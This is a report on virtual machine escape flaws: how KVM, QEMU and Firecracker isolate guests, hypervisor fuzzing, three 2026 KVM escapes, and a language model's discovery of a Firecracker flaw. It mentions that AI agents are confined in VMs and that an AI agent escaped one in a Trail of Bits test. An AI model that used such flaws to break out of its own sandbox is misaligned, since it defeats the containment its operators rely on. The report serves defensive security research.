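# Using frontier language models to find virtual machine escape vulnerabilities for defence

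## What separates a virtual machine from its host, and how the separation fails

A virtual machine is a computer that exists in software. It gives an operating system a virtual processor, memory, disk and network card, and the operating system runs much as it would on physical hardware. The physical computer and its own operating system are the host, and the system inside the virtual machine is the guest. One host can run many guests at once. The hypervisor is the software that runs the guests and keeps them apart from each other and from the host. A VM escape, or guest-to-host escape, occurs when code in a guest reads, changes or runs things on the host.

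Cloud providers depend on the separation because they rent parts of one server to customers who have no reason to trust each other. Nearly everything in the public cloud runs inside a virtual machine, and providers have to assume that the workloads sharing a machine are hostile, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a report from the AI company Anthropic (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Baviskar, Sanoj and Nath (2026), in *From Hypervisor to Container*, a survey of 118 papers on cloud isolation, explain that sharing hardware makes the cloud efficient but means one escaped guest can compromise the whole server. Malware analysts use the same separation on a smaller scale. They open a suspicious file inside a guest, watch what it does, and then discard the guest.

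People who run AI agents (language models that act through tools over many steps) have adopted the practice too. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a post from the security firm Trail of Bits, gives the usual reasoning. An agent needs broad freedom to download, build and debug software, so its owner gives it a virtual machine that contains nothing of value and can be switched off at any moment. Cloud companies now sell this setup. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives each user session on its agent service its own microVM (a virtual machine with very few virtual devices) and destroys it when the session ends, according to its documentation, *Use isolated sessions for agents*. InfoQ (2026) reported that Microsoft's hosted agents also run in a separate virtual machine for each session. Unlike earlier software run in guests, an agent may itself be good at finding flaws.

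### The path of a network packet

A guest runs most of the time without involving the host, because current processors have virtualization extensions that let the guest's instructions run directly on the physical chip at close to full speed. The hypervisor gives the processor a list of actions that the guest may not complete alone. When the guest attempts one, the processor leaves guest mode and resumes running host code, an event called a VM exit.

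On a Linux host, the code that takes over is KVM, the part of the kernel that lets Linux act as a hypervisor. Felix Wilhelm of Google's Project Zero wrote in 2021 that almost all large cloud and hosting providers outside Microsoft's Azure run on KVM. KVM manages the processor and memory and leaves most devices to the virtual machine monitor (VMM), an ordinary host program that gives a guest its virtual disk, network card and so on. Each virtual machine has its own VMM process. The standard VMM is QEMU, which powers most Linux virtualization systems, according to *MAD Bugs* by the security firm Calif. Newer VMMs such as Firecracker and crosvm emulate far fewer devices and are written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors.

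When a program in the guest sends a network packet, the guest's kernel passes it to the driver for the virtual network card. This driver typically follows virtio, an open standard for communication between drivers and devices. It places the packet in memory that both guest and host can reach, then adds an entry to a queue in that same memory. The entry holds an address, a length, flags and the position of the next entry. All the buffers come from the guest, as *Virtio on Linux* in the Linux kernel documentation explains, so the host must treat each of these values as one an attacker may have chosen.

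Oracle engineers have published a walk through the rest of the journey, for the plainest configuration:

1. The guest's driver writes to a "doorbell" register on the virtual card. The write causes a VM exit, and KVM starts running.
2. KVM wakes the QEMU process.
3. QEMU's virtual network card reads the queue entry and fetches the packet.
4. QEMU makes a system call that copies the packet into the host kernel's network code.
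5. The host kernel sends the packet out, through a software network port called a TAP device or through the physical card, and eventually the processor goes back to running the guest.

An incoming packet passes through the same layers in reverse. A disk request follows the same path as an outgoing packet until it reaches QEMU, which then typically reads or writes a disk image file on the host.

Operators often change this route for speed or convenience, which also changes where the risk lies. With vhost, a driver in the host kernel handles the queues instead of QEMU. This avoids switching between the kernel and QEMU, but Oracle notes that it exposes more kernel code to the guest, where a flaw does more damage. A variant, vhost-user, hands the work to a separate host process, which needs full access to the guest's memory. QEMU can also pass packets to libslirp instead of a TAP device. This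 helper library provides the guest's networking from inside the QEMU process. Such helpers are easy to overlook. The Trail of Bits tester had never heard of libslirp before an AI agent used flaws in it to escape a virtual machine.

The attack surface is all the host code that a guest can cause to run on data it controls, and a mistake anywhere in that code can produce an escape. Many of these mistakes are forms of memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. A virtual card might copy as many bytes as the queue entry specifies without checking that they fit in the destination, and so overwrite whatever lies beyond it (a buffer overflow). Or a program might release a piece of memory and keep using it after something else has been stored there (a use-after-free). Either can happen in a virtual device, in libslirp, in the host's network code or in KVM. The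 separation can also fail in the processor, where guests that share caches can sometimes infer each other's data, though this is not an escape.

Most of the flaws have historically been in QEMU, which emulates many devices. The real-world escapes that Baviskar and colleagues cite came through its emulated Cirrus graphics card and NE2000 network card, hardware designs from the 1980s and 1990s. When Wilhelm wrote in 2021, the large majority of disclosed flaws and every publicly available exploit for KVM systems involved QEMU. Wilhelm's own escape, which took one person about two months, was as far as Wilhelm knew the first published one to use a flaw in KVM alone.

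### Memory translation and nested virtualization

KVM's most delicate job is managing memory. On any modern computer, programs use virtual addresses, and the operating system keeps page tables that map them to physical addresses. The memory management unit (MMU), a part of the processor, looks up these mappings. A guest keeps page tables too, but its "physical" addresses are not real ones, because the host decides where each piece of guest memory sits. Every access therefore needs two translations, from guest virtual to guest physical and from guest physical to host physical. The Linux kernel documentation's *The x86 kvm shadow mmu* sets the security requirement that a guest must not be able to touch host memory not assigned to it.

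Processors with two-dimensional paging (Intel's EPT or AMD's NPT) do both translations in hardware, using one set of tables from the guest and another from KVM. Older processors could do only one, so for those KVM's shadow MMU builds a merged table that maps guest virtual addresses directly to host physical ones. Whenever the guest edits its own page tables, KVM has to update the merged table to match. KVM normally blocks writes to the guest's tables so that every edit causes an exit it can act on. Because catching every write is slow, in some cases it lets the guest edit freely and updates the merged table later. If KVM makes a mistake in these updates, a leftover entry can let the guest access memory that the host has since put to another use.

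Nested virtualization keeps all this code in use, though two-dimensional paging might otherwise have replaced it. In nested virtualization, a guest runs its own hypervisor, with further guests inside it. Engineers call the real host L0, the outer guest L1 and the inner guest L2. A program in L2 needs three translations (L2 virtual to L2 physical, L2 physical to L1 physical, L1 physical to host physical), but the hardware can do only two. KVM therefore uses the shadow code to merge the last two into one table. SC Media, a security trade publication, reported in July 2026 that the shadow MMU had contained a use-after-free known as Januscape since 2010, in code that most standard deployments skip but nested virtualization uses.

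Nesting also requires KVM to emulate the processor's virtualization instructions for L1 and to check the settings that L1 supplies for L2. In the flaw Wilhelm found, KVM checked these settings in guest memory before copying them, so the guest could change them in between. KVM enables nesting by default on Intel and AMD processors, so a guest can reach this code unless an administrator or the VMM has disabled it. The feature is in demand, partly because newer Windows versions use virtualization for their own security.

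### What an attacker gains

The term "escape flaw" covers results of very different severity. The mildest is a crash of the VMM, which also stops its one guest. QEMU's developers mostly don't consider this a security problem. Under the rules in QEMU's *Security* documentation, a crash that only a guest administrator can trigger is self-inflicted, since an administrator could have shut the machine down anyway. If an ordinary user of the guest can trigger it, the crash may count as a security problem. A guest that crashes the host kernel is more serious, because every other guest on the server stops too.

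A leak of host memory lets the guest read bytes that do not belong to it, and its severity depends on where those bytes come from. A leak limited to the VMM process exposes mainly the attacker's own guest's data, plus any credentials the process holds and the addresses of its code and data. A leak from the host kernel can expose other tenants' data.

QEMU's developers call it an escape when an attacker runs code inside the VMM process. The attacker can then do whatever that process is allowed to do. By design, the process should have access only to what its guest can already reach. The developers acknowledge an exception, because QEMU needs to make system calls to the host kernel and a guest does not. Linux can confine the process further, for example by running it under an unprivileged account and filtering its system calls. The management software that launches QEMU applies most of these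 restrictions, so a QEMU process started by hand may lack them. To control the host, an attacker in a well-confined process still needs another flaw, often a local privilege escalation, which lets an ordinary account take full control of its operating system.

The worst case is an attacker controlling the host kernel, because they can then take over every virtual machine on the hardware. A flaw in KVM can give an attacker that control directly. Wilhelm pointed out that KVM cannot be sandboxed, because it is part of the kernel that would have to enforce the sandbox. A KVM exploit also works against cloud providers that have replaced QEMU with their own VMM.

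Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) announced kvmCTF, a programme that pays outsiders who demonstrate some of these failures in KVM from inside a test guest. A full escape earns $250,000. Writing to any host address earns $100,000, and reading from any host address earns $50,000. A "relative" write, which reaches only memory at some offset from a particular object, also earns $50,000. Denial of service earns $20,000 and a relative read $10,000.

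Reads and writes have separate prices because most exploits need both. An exploit is a working program that turns a flaw into a result the attacker wants, and operating systems make that harder by placing code and data at random addresses each time they start. An attacker who can write anywhere in memory still doesn't know where anything is, so Carlini and colleagues call such a write blind. An unauthorised read supplies the addresses, and the attacker can then use the write to change something useful, such as a record of who holds which privileges. Sometimes one flaw allows both, but often an attacker has to chain two or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Carlini and colleagues tested, combined two, three and sometimes four flaws to take control of a Linux kernel from an ordinary account. So a flaw that lets a guest write outside its memory can be serious and still not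 be enough for an escape on its own. Even with a flaw as strong as the one Wilhelm had found, the exploit took several weeks to develop.

### How containers differ

A container, though often confused with a virtual machine, is a group of ordinary processes on the host, with restrictions on what they can see and use. It has no kernel of its own, so its programs make system calls directly to the host's kernel, and a local privilege escalation flaw there may be all an attacker needs to get out. In a virtual machine, the same flaw gives the attacker control of the guest's kernel, but they must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

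In *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), a bulletin on flaws in a widely used container tool, AWS said that it does not consider containers a security boundary and does not use them to keep customers apart. *The Ideal Versus the Real* (2019), a history of virtual machines and containers, ranks the two less readily, noting that they expose different parts of the host's code and that both fall short of perfect isolation. AWS's position seems safer for a provider with hostile tenants, though it does not show how well any particular virtual machine will contain an attacker.

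### How a language model looks for flaws

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds it. An N-day is a flaw that is publicly known or already fixed by the maintainers, but still present on many machines. kvmCTF pays only for zero-days, but Carlini and colleagues argue that N-days can be more dangerous, because attackers can learn where to look from the published fix. The patch gap is the time between a fix at the source and its arrival on the machines that need it. Part of this gap comes from backporting, in which a distributor carries a fix from the newest version of a program into the older one its users run. Trail of Bits found that Debian 12, an older Linux release that still receives security updates, shipped a copy of libslirp with one published vulnerability and a second flaw that the library's developers had fixed without marking it as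 a security issue.

A model can look for either kind, and the basic procedure is simple. Carlini and colleagues put the target program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, start an agent there, and give it a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The software that gives the agent its tools, tasks and checks is called the harness. The agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for instance that nothing limits a certain length field. It then runs the program to test the hypothesis, adding debugging output where that helps, and tries another if the first fails. It finishes by either stating that it found no bug or writing a report with a demonstration and the steps to reproduce the bug. When the target is a VMM, running the program means starting a guest and having it send odd requests to a virtual device.

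A language model can produce a convincing account of a flaw that isn't there. Running the program with a tool such as AddressSanitizer guards against this, because the tool stops the program the moment it touches memory it shouldn't, leaving little doubt that the flaw is real. The makers of the Firefox browser received 112 such reports from an earlier Anthropic model, and all were real. The Linux kernel has a similar tool, KASAN, and kvmCTF accepts its alarms as proof for some of the lower rewards. Logic errors, where the program does the wrong thing without touching forbidden memory, don't trigger these tools, so reports of them are harder to verify.

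To cover a large program, the harness repeats the loop many times. The model first scores each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs, and separate agents then take one file each, starting with the highest scores. A final agent checks that each reported bug is real and interesting, which removes those that are technically valid but would affect one user in a million. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

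## The baseline: hypervisor fuzzing and the three KVM escapes reported by Hyunwoo Kim

Fuzzing was the main automated method for finding software flaws before language models could read code well enough to look for them. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs, feeds them to a program and watches for crashes. Many fuzzers also measure coverage, meaning which lines of the program each input runs, and modify the inputs that reach new lines to generate more. Fuzzing requires no understanding of the program and can run unattended for weeks, and each crash comes with the input that caused it.

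Fuzzing works best on programs that take one input and finish, such as an image decoder. If a fuzzer changes a few bytes of a valid picture, the decoder will usually still process most of it. Virtual devices are harder to fuzz, partly because they hold state. A virtual disk controller may ignore nearly every command until the guest has reset it, set its queue addresses and switched it on, so the effect of a command depends on the commands that came before it.

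The other difficulty is that a useful request is rarely stored in one place. A device register may hold the address of a structure in guest memory, which holds the address of a second structure, which points to the data. A fuzzer that fills these structures with random bytes produces random addresses. Almost none of them point to anything usable, so the device rejects the request before any interesting code runs.

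### Fuzzing virtual devices

*NecoFuzz* (Ishii, Fukai and Shinagawa, 2026) summarises several ways researchers have tried to get around this. An early fuzzer called VDF logged the traffic to a device and used the logs as its starting inputs. HYPER-CUBE ran a small custom operating system in the guest that sent requests at high speed, without measuring coverage. NYX built its inputs from a description of the device's protocol, which somebody had to write by hand.

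V-Shuttle handles the linked structures by intercepting the virtual device's reads from guest memory and supplying fuzzing data at that point, so the fuzzer no longer has to guess valid addresses. Baviskar and colleagues report that it found 35 previously unknown flaws in QEMU and VirtualBox, which received 17 CVE numbers, the identifiers used in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Fuzzers detect crashes, so this count probably includes both flaws that could support an escape and flaws that only stop a virtual machine.

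None of these tools tests nested virtualization. They send requests to devices, whereas a guest hypervisor uses dedicated processor instructions that KVM has to emulate.

### NecoFuzz and nested virtualization

A guest hypervisor (L1) starts an inner guest by giving KVM a structure that describes the complete state of a virtual processor. Intel's version has more than 150 fields, and many are valid only in combination with others. Ishii and colleagues built a tool that turns randomly filled structures into valid ones, and it changed an average of 493 of 8,000 bits. A random structure therefore has practically no chance of being valid, and KVM rejects it at an early check. Fully valid structures aren't much use for fuzzing either, because the flaws tend to be in how a hypervisor handles states it should have rejected.

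NecoFuzz generates structures near the boundary between the two. It starts with random bytes, corrects each field to the nearest valid value, and then flips one to eight bits in each of a few fields, so most of the structure passes KVM's checks but one or two details are wrong. The validity rules come from Bochs, an open-source processor emulator. Intel's manual leaves out some rules, so NecoFuzz also tests its structures on the real processor and compares the outcome with the result expected under its own rules. Two further components vary the instructions the guest hypervisor issues and the processor features the host offers it. The host runs directly on hardware, and a watchdog restarts it after a crash.

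Ishii and colleagues ran the fuzzer on KVM five times for 48 hours each and measured how much of the code specific to nested virtualization it reached. The table gives median coverage for the two fuzzers and single-run figures for two sets of hand-written tests.

| Tool | Intel (1,681 lines) | AMD (387 lines) |
|---|---|---|
| NecoFuzz | 84.7% | 74.2% |
| Syzkaller, an existing kernel fuzzer | 61.4% | 7.0% |
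| Selftests, shipped with Linux | 57.8% | 73.4% |
| KVM-unit-tests | 72.0% | 69.8% |

Syzkaller did badly on AMD because it has no harness for AMD's instructions. The hand-written tests are a harder comparison. NecoFuzz barely beats them on AMD, even though Selftests takes only about 80 seconds. Ishii and colleagues argue that coverage alone understates what a fuzzer tries, because a fixed test runs a line with the same few values every time. In support of this, NecoFuzz found six previously unreported flaws, including two in KVM, three in the Xen hypervisor and one in VirtualBox. Developers confirmed all six and had fixed four by the time the paper appeared.

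Most of the six flaws came from a missing check on a value supplied by the guest hypervisor. For example, Xen copied a field describing the inner processor's activity state without checking it, and a bad value could make the whole host stop responding. One of the KVM flaws caused a write outside the bounds of an array, but only on hosts with nested virtualization enabled and two-dimensional paging disabled. Ishii and colleagues don't describe a working escape that uses any of the six.

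The fuzzer's coverage was measured only in the files devoted to nested virtualization, which leaves out the shadow MMU because ordinary guests can use that code too. Its test guest has a single virtual processor, so it cannot trigger flaws that need two processors to act at the same time. In attempts to reproduce some known nested-virtualization flaws, the detection tools missed them; a guest may gain a privilege it should not have without causing a crash.

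Fuzzing can nevertheless find flaws in the shadow MMU. On 4 March 2026, two Amazon employees, Alexander Bulekov and Fred Griffoul, reported a use-after-free that they had found there by fuzzing. Roy (2026) published the details for Red Hat in *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free*. The flaw concerns KVM's reverse map, which records the shadow-table entries that point to each page of guest memory, so that KVM can find and remove them later. In one situation, KVM overwrote an entry without deleting its record. When KVM later freed the memory that held the entry, the record still pointed to that memory.

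A developer had introduced the mistake in kernel 5.13 while rearranging code, believing the situation could not arise, but had overlooked one way for a guest to change its page tables. According to Roy, the flaw let a guest crash the host or corrupt its kernel memory, which might help the guest escape. The maintainers had final patches ready two days after the report.

### Januscape

Hyunwoo Kim, an independent vulnerability researcher, found a much older flaw, CVE-2026-53359, in the same code. *Januscape* (Kim, 2026) announced it in early July 2026, after KVM's developers had fixed it.

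KVM stores its merged page tables in units called shadow pages. Each has an address, which identifies the part of guest memory it covers, and a role, which records what kind of page it is. When KVM needs a shadow page, it first looks for an existing one to reuse. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, explains that the check for reuse compared only addresses. Two shadow pages can have the same address but different roles, so KVM sometimes reused the wrong kind.

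The damage appears later, through the reverse map. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359 kernel* (2026) describes how KVM files a record under one page number but, because of the mistaken role, calculates a different number when it tries to delete that record. The record therefore remains after KVM frees the shadow page it points into, and any code that later follows the record uses freed memory. The result resembles that of the Amazon flaw, and KVM's developers had already fixed another way of reaching it. Their fix for Januscape adds one condition, so that KVM reuses a shadow page only if both address and role match.

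Usually the host kernel detects that its records are inconsistent and shuts down. In rarer cases the host has already reused the freed memory, and KVM's cleanup writes a value into it. According to The Hacker News, an attacker controls where this value is written but not what it is. Kim published a demonstration that crashes the host and withheld a second program that takes it over.

The main outside evidence for the withheld program is Google's reward. Kim used Januscape as a zero-day in kvmCTF, which requires entrants to prove their attack worked by capturing a piece of data called a flag (Google, 2024). Ars Technica's headline, *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026), and Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* both give the payment as $250,000. Google pays that much only for a full escape, so it presumably saw one succeed.

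An attacker needs root (full administrative control) inside the guest, and the host must offer that guest nested virtualization. Cloud customers normally have root on the machines they rent, so in practice the hosts at risk are those that offer nested virtualization. Turning it off prevents the escape, but changing the VMM doesn't help because the flaw is in the kernel. Kim named Google's and Amazon's clouds as the kind of environment the flaw threatens. Kim also noted that some Linux distributions, including Red Hat's, let any local user open KVM's device file. On those systems, the flaw also allows local privilege escalation.

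Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* rates the flaw "Important". Shortly after the disclosure, UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known attacks. But an AI agent later used Januscape in a test by Trail of Bits.

### Why nobody noticed for 16 years

The faulty check entered Linux in August 2010, and the fix reached the main kernel on 19 June 2026. For comparison, the flaw Felix Wilhelm used in his KVM escape, described in *An EPYC escape* (2021), affected only kernels from 5.10 to pre-release versions of 5.12.

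Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs gave one explanation in SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*. The shadow MMU code now runs mainly for nested virtualization, an optional feature, so it got very little review. It had also largely lost the testing that code gets from constant use, when bugs cause failures that users report.

The available tools would probably have missed the flaw as well. Device fuzzers never reach this code. Ishii and colleagues describe their fuzzer as the first to target nested virtualization systematically, but it uses a single virtual processor, while Kim's public demonstration relies on a race, in which operations running at the same time have to collide. The Hacker News reports that the demonstration takes seconds to minutes. Someone reviewing the code could also have missed the flaw, because the reuse check looks reasonable until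 one works out that two pages with different roles can share an address and traces the consequences through the reverse map to a crash elsewhere.

The flaw became more dangerous during its 16 years. Major cloud providers have offered nested virtualization only since about 2017, according to Ishii and colleagues. Before then, a cloud customer whose host used two-dimensional paging had no obvious way to reach the shadow code, and researchers had less reason to study it. They gained another incentive in 2024, when kvmCTF began offering rewards for KVM escapes.

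Once people examined the shadow MMU closely, at least three separate use-after-frees came to light between March and July 2026: the one from Amazon, Januscape, and Zapscape, which Kim found later. Krell expects the same to happen in other neglected code as AI makes searching easier, with more 10- and 15-year-old bugs surfacing within 12 to 18 months. Krell works on AI security products and gave no figures for this, but the history of the shadow MMU makes it plausible, since the flaws there went unfound until someone spent the time to look.

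### ITScape and Zapscape

Kim reported two other KVM escapes in 2026. Like Januscape, both are in KVM itself, and both require root in the guest.

| | Januscape | ITScape | Zapscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE number | CVE-2026-53359 | CVE-2026-46316 | CVE-2026-64561 |
| Processors | Intel and AMD | ARM | AMD, and some Intel configurations |
| Part of KVM | Shadow MMU | Interrupt controller | Shadow MMU |
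| Present in Linux | August 2010 to June 2026 | April 2024 to June 2026 | July 2020 to July 2026 |
| Nested virtualization | Required | Not listed as a condition | Required |
| Public demonstration | Crashes the host | Runs code on an emulated host | Runs code on an emulated host |

*ITScape*, the first of the three reports, came out in June. It describes a race condition in KVM's emulation of the ARM component that routes interrupts from devices to processors. If operations on this component overlap, KVM can release the same object twice, which a guest can exploit to run code in the host kernel. To Kim's knowledge, this was the first published escape from KVM on ARM. The flaw was only two years old, and its stated conditions do not include nested virtualization, so neglect of an old, optional feature cannot explain every KVM escape.

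The public ITScape demonstration is not a complete attack on a real cloud. It runs on an emulated processor and uses a test program on the host to set up parts of the guest, which a cloud customer could not do. Kim says that a complete version exists and that an attacker who knew the provider's software would not find it difficult to adapt the public one. These claims have no outside confirmation comparable to the kvmCTF reward, but Kim's record makes them credible.

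Zapscape is also in the shadow MMU but has a different cause. In *Zapscape*, Kim traces it to the code that frees shadow pages when KVM needs to reclaim them. Freeing one page can lead KVM to free the pages below it, and when it did so, KVM did not check whether a page was still in use as the top of another table. On Intel, the flaw is reachable only if the host offers its guests both four-level and five-level page tables for nested virtualization, a restriction that Januscape does not have.

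The published Zapscape program attacks Linux 7.1.3, the release that brought the Januscape fix to the 7.1 kernel series. A provider that promptly installed this July update was still exposed to a second escape through the same component. The Zapscape fix is dated 21 July, a little over two weeks after that release. On the same page, Kim says that KVM vulnerabilities will keep appearing and advises operators to set up a patching process for their hosts that they can sustain.

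### Whether Kim used AI tools

It is not known whether AI helped find these flaws. Kim does not mention AI tools in the Januscape announcement or on the ITScape and Zapscape pages.

Kim's record shows that such help was not strictly necessary. Kim's personal site lists kernel flaws with CVE numbers going back to 2022, before language models could do this kind of work. It also lists three awards of $51,337 to $81,337 each from kernelCTF, Google's reward programme for attacks on the Linux kernel. Someone with that background could plausibly find a missing comparison in the shadow MMU by reading the code.

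The pace in 2026 is harder to interpret. Excluding the three KVM escapes, the same site lists four Linux kernel flaws with 2024 numbers, one with a 2025 number and ten with 2026 numbers. AI assistance could explain the increase, but so could more time spent on the work, or the discovery of a productive type of bug, since several of the 2026 entries are variants of each other. Wilhelm's escape is a safer example of what one person could do without a frontier model, because Wilhelm published it in 2021.

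## Claude Mythos Preview finds a flaw in a memory-safe virtual machine monitor

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model with unusual skill at attacking software, and limited access to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. A technical post by Carlini and colleagues, published the same day, reports that the model found a memory-corruption flaw in a virtual machine monitor (VMM) used in production. The VMM is written in a memory-safe language, which should prevent most memory corruption.

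Carlini and colleagues withheld the VMM's name because its developers had not yet fixed the flaw. The flaw lets a malicious guest write outside the intended bounds of memory within the VMM's own process on the host. An attacker could easily use this for denial of service, and conceivably as one step in a longer attack. Mythos Preview could not turn the flaw into a working exploit, so it did not achieve an escape.

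### What memory safety guarantees

In C, the language of QEMU and most of the Linux kernel, a program can compute any address and try to write there. The language doesn't check that the address belongs to the object the programmer intended, or that the object still exists. Memory-safe languages prevent both mistakes. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects any program that could use a piece after releasing it. Rust also checks positions in a list while the program runs. If a program tries to access the 20th entry in a list of 16, it crashes, whereas the same mistake in C would be a buffer overflow.

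Rust allows exceptions to its memory-safety guarantees. Inside a block marked "unsafe", a programmer may use raw pointers (plain memory addresses), and the compiler does not check that they are valid. Carlini and colleagues note that Java and Python have similar ways around their own protections.

They argue that a VMM cannot avoid unsafe code, because software that deals with hardware eventually has to handle raw pointers. For example, all of a guest's memory is a large block inside the VMM process on the host, and the guest can rewrite it at any time while the VMM runs. Rust's rules rely on the compiler being able to track everything that might change a piece of memory, but it can't track the guest's writes. So when a virtual network card fetches a packet, some unsafe code has to convert the address supplied by the guest into an address in the VMM process.

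An unsafe block is usually correct only under some condition, for instance that a queue never has more entries than its allocated memory can hold. The compiler does not check this condition, so the programmer has to maintain it, often in safe code elsewhere in the program. If a change to that safe code breaks the condition, the unsafe block can start writing out of bounds even though nobody has edited it.

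Memory corruption in a Rust program nearly always involves unsafe code, and Carlini and colleagues trace this flaw to an unsafe operation. Memory safety still helps defenders because reviewers can concentrate on the unsafe blocks. But they also have to check any code that those blocks depend on, which may be far away.

### The likely match in Firecracker

That same afternoon, in *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), AWS disclosed an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, its open-source Rust VMM, and thanked Anthropic for reporting it.

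The flaw concerns the order in which a guest sets up a virtio device. The guest's driver first agrees with the device on a list of features, then gives the location and size of each queue, and finally switches the device on. After that, the queue settings should stay fixed, because the device relies on them. A Firecracker guest can reach these settings through either of two "transports". The default, MMIO, already enforced the order, but the other, which presents the device as a PCI card, did not. As a result, a guest could change a queue's size after activation and cause an out-of-bounds access on the host, according to Anthropic's (2026) public list of its disclosed findings.

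According to the release notes for *Firecracker v1.14.4*, the PCI transport now rejects queue settings that arrive at the wrong stage, as the MMIO transport already did. The flaw resembles the one Wilhelm found in KVM, which let a guest change settings after the host had checked them.

AWS lists several conditions for an attack:

- The attacker needs root in the guest.
- The operator must have turned on the PCI transport, which is off by default.
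- The host must run Firecracker 1.13.0 to 1.14.3, or 1.15.0. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 contain the fix.
- Running code on the host, as opposed to crashing the VMM, requires something more, such as a custom guest kernel or particular settings for snapshots (saved copies of a running virtual machine).

AWS said the flaw affected none of its own services. Operators who could not upgrade could return to the slower MMIO transport. AWS asked anyone maintaining a modified copy of Firecracker to add the fix.

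The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *Out-of-bounds Write in Firecracker virtio-pci Transport* (2026), rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 under an older version of the standard scoring system and 8.7 under a newer one. Both scores count as "high", even though the record rates the attack as complex. The record also lists division by zero as a second weakness. Rust stops a program that divides by zero, so a guest could probably crash Firecracker without corrupting any memory.

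The same Firecracker release fixed another problem that memory safety does not address. A guest could make the virtual random-number device allocate more host memory than the guest had provided. Rust does not restrict how much memory a program allocates, so the developers had to add a limit.

The flaw in the unnamed VMM is probably the Firecracker flaw, though neither Anthropic's post nor AWS's bulletin says so. Both are out-of-bounds writes that a guest can trigger in a production VMM written in a memory-safe language, and Anthropic reported both. The extra conditions that AWS gives for running code would also help explain why Mythos Preview got no further than a crash. Firecracker is the only VMM among the CVE records on Anthropic's list, as updated on 2 November 2026.

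The flaw AWS fixed may not be the one Carlini and colleagues described in April. They wrote that the flaw had no patch, while AWS announced fixed versions that day, though the simplest explanation is that they finished writing before the fix came out. Anthropic's list also omits projects whose disclosure period is still running, so the April flaw could be in another VMM not yet listed.

Anthropic can settle the matter by releasing the document that demonstrates the VMM flaw. Carlini and colleagues published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of that document and promised to release it later. Anyone could then hash the document and check that it is the one the researchers held in April. The hash on Anthropic's list does not help, because it was made from a different document with a different function.

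Carlini and colleagues call the crash a denial-of-service attack "on the host". If AWS's bulletin describes the same flaw, the attack crashes the Firecracker process, which would stop only the attacker's own guest.

### How the model searched, and who checked the results

Mythos Preview found the VMM flaw with the same harness that Carlini and colleagues used on OpenBSD. The model ranks the source files, and each agent takes a different one, which makes it less likely that hundreds of agents will report the same bug. A file that could not contain a flaw, such as one that only defines constants, gets the lowest score, 1. A file that parses raw data from the internet or checks users' identities might score 5, so code that reads a guest's virtio queues should rank near the top. For almost all the flaws, people gave no help between the first prompt and the finished report.

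The researchers sometimes ask the model to write an exploit to help decide which reports are urgent. This proved useful with a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The compiler had not applied a standard protection to the vulnerable code, though someone reading the source might have assumed that the protection would block an attack. Mythos Preview produced an exploit that gave an outsider full control of the server. The model's failed attempt to exploit the VMM flaw is weaker evidence than this success. It suggests that an exploit is difficult, but a stronger model or a patient expert might still write one.

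After the final agent has screened the reports, Anthropic pays outside security specialists to reproduce the most serious findings before it sends them to maintainers. By April these specialists had reviewed 198 reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, if this agreement held for the findings still waiting, they had more than a thousand further critical flaws.

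By 2 November, according to Anthropic, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. This rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. The rate may be lower among the remaining candidates, because Anthropic prioritises those it considers critical or high severity.

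The agreement on severity had barely changed, at 88.0% of 1,868 findings, but it varied widely between ratings:

| Claude's rating | Findings | Share given the same rating by the outside firm |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 56% |
| High | 1,128 | 96% |
| Medium | 404 | 91% |
| Low | 34 | 79% |

The overall figure is high mainly because most findings are in the "high" category, where Claude and the firms nearly always agree. When Claude rated a flaw as critical, the firms chose a lower rating in 44% of cases, usually "high". Anthropic attributes this to the firms' knowledge of how each project judges severity. Given these lower ratings, April's estimate of more than a thousand further critical flaws now looks too high.

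Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure of impact than the firms' confirmations. By November it had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, most of them directly and without an outside check, and it knew of patches for 629.

### The evidence for a jump in exploitation

A month before the April announcement, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues argue that Mythos Preview changed this, and their main evidence is a test on Firefox. They asked each model to write working exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In 29 more cases, Mythos Preview gained control of processor registers, which is a large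 step towards an exploit.

The test left out the sandbox that Firefox puts around this engine, so the exploits took over the engine but would not have been enough to take over a user's computer. Similarly, an attacker who gains control of a well-confined VMM process must still break out of that confinement.

The other test used about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes important software. Each model got one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Anthropic graded the worst crash the model could cause on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to a full control-flow hijack at tier 5, in which the attacker decides what the program executes next.

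Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once, but went no higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the lowest two tiers and a handful in the next two, and it achieved full hijacks on ten fully patched targets. It caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as either earlier model, but its improvement in exploitation was far larger, since neither of them had achieved a hijack.

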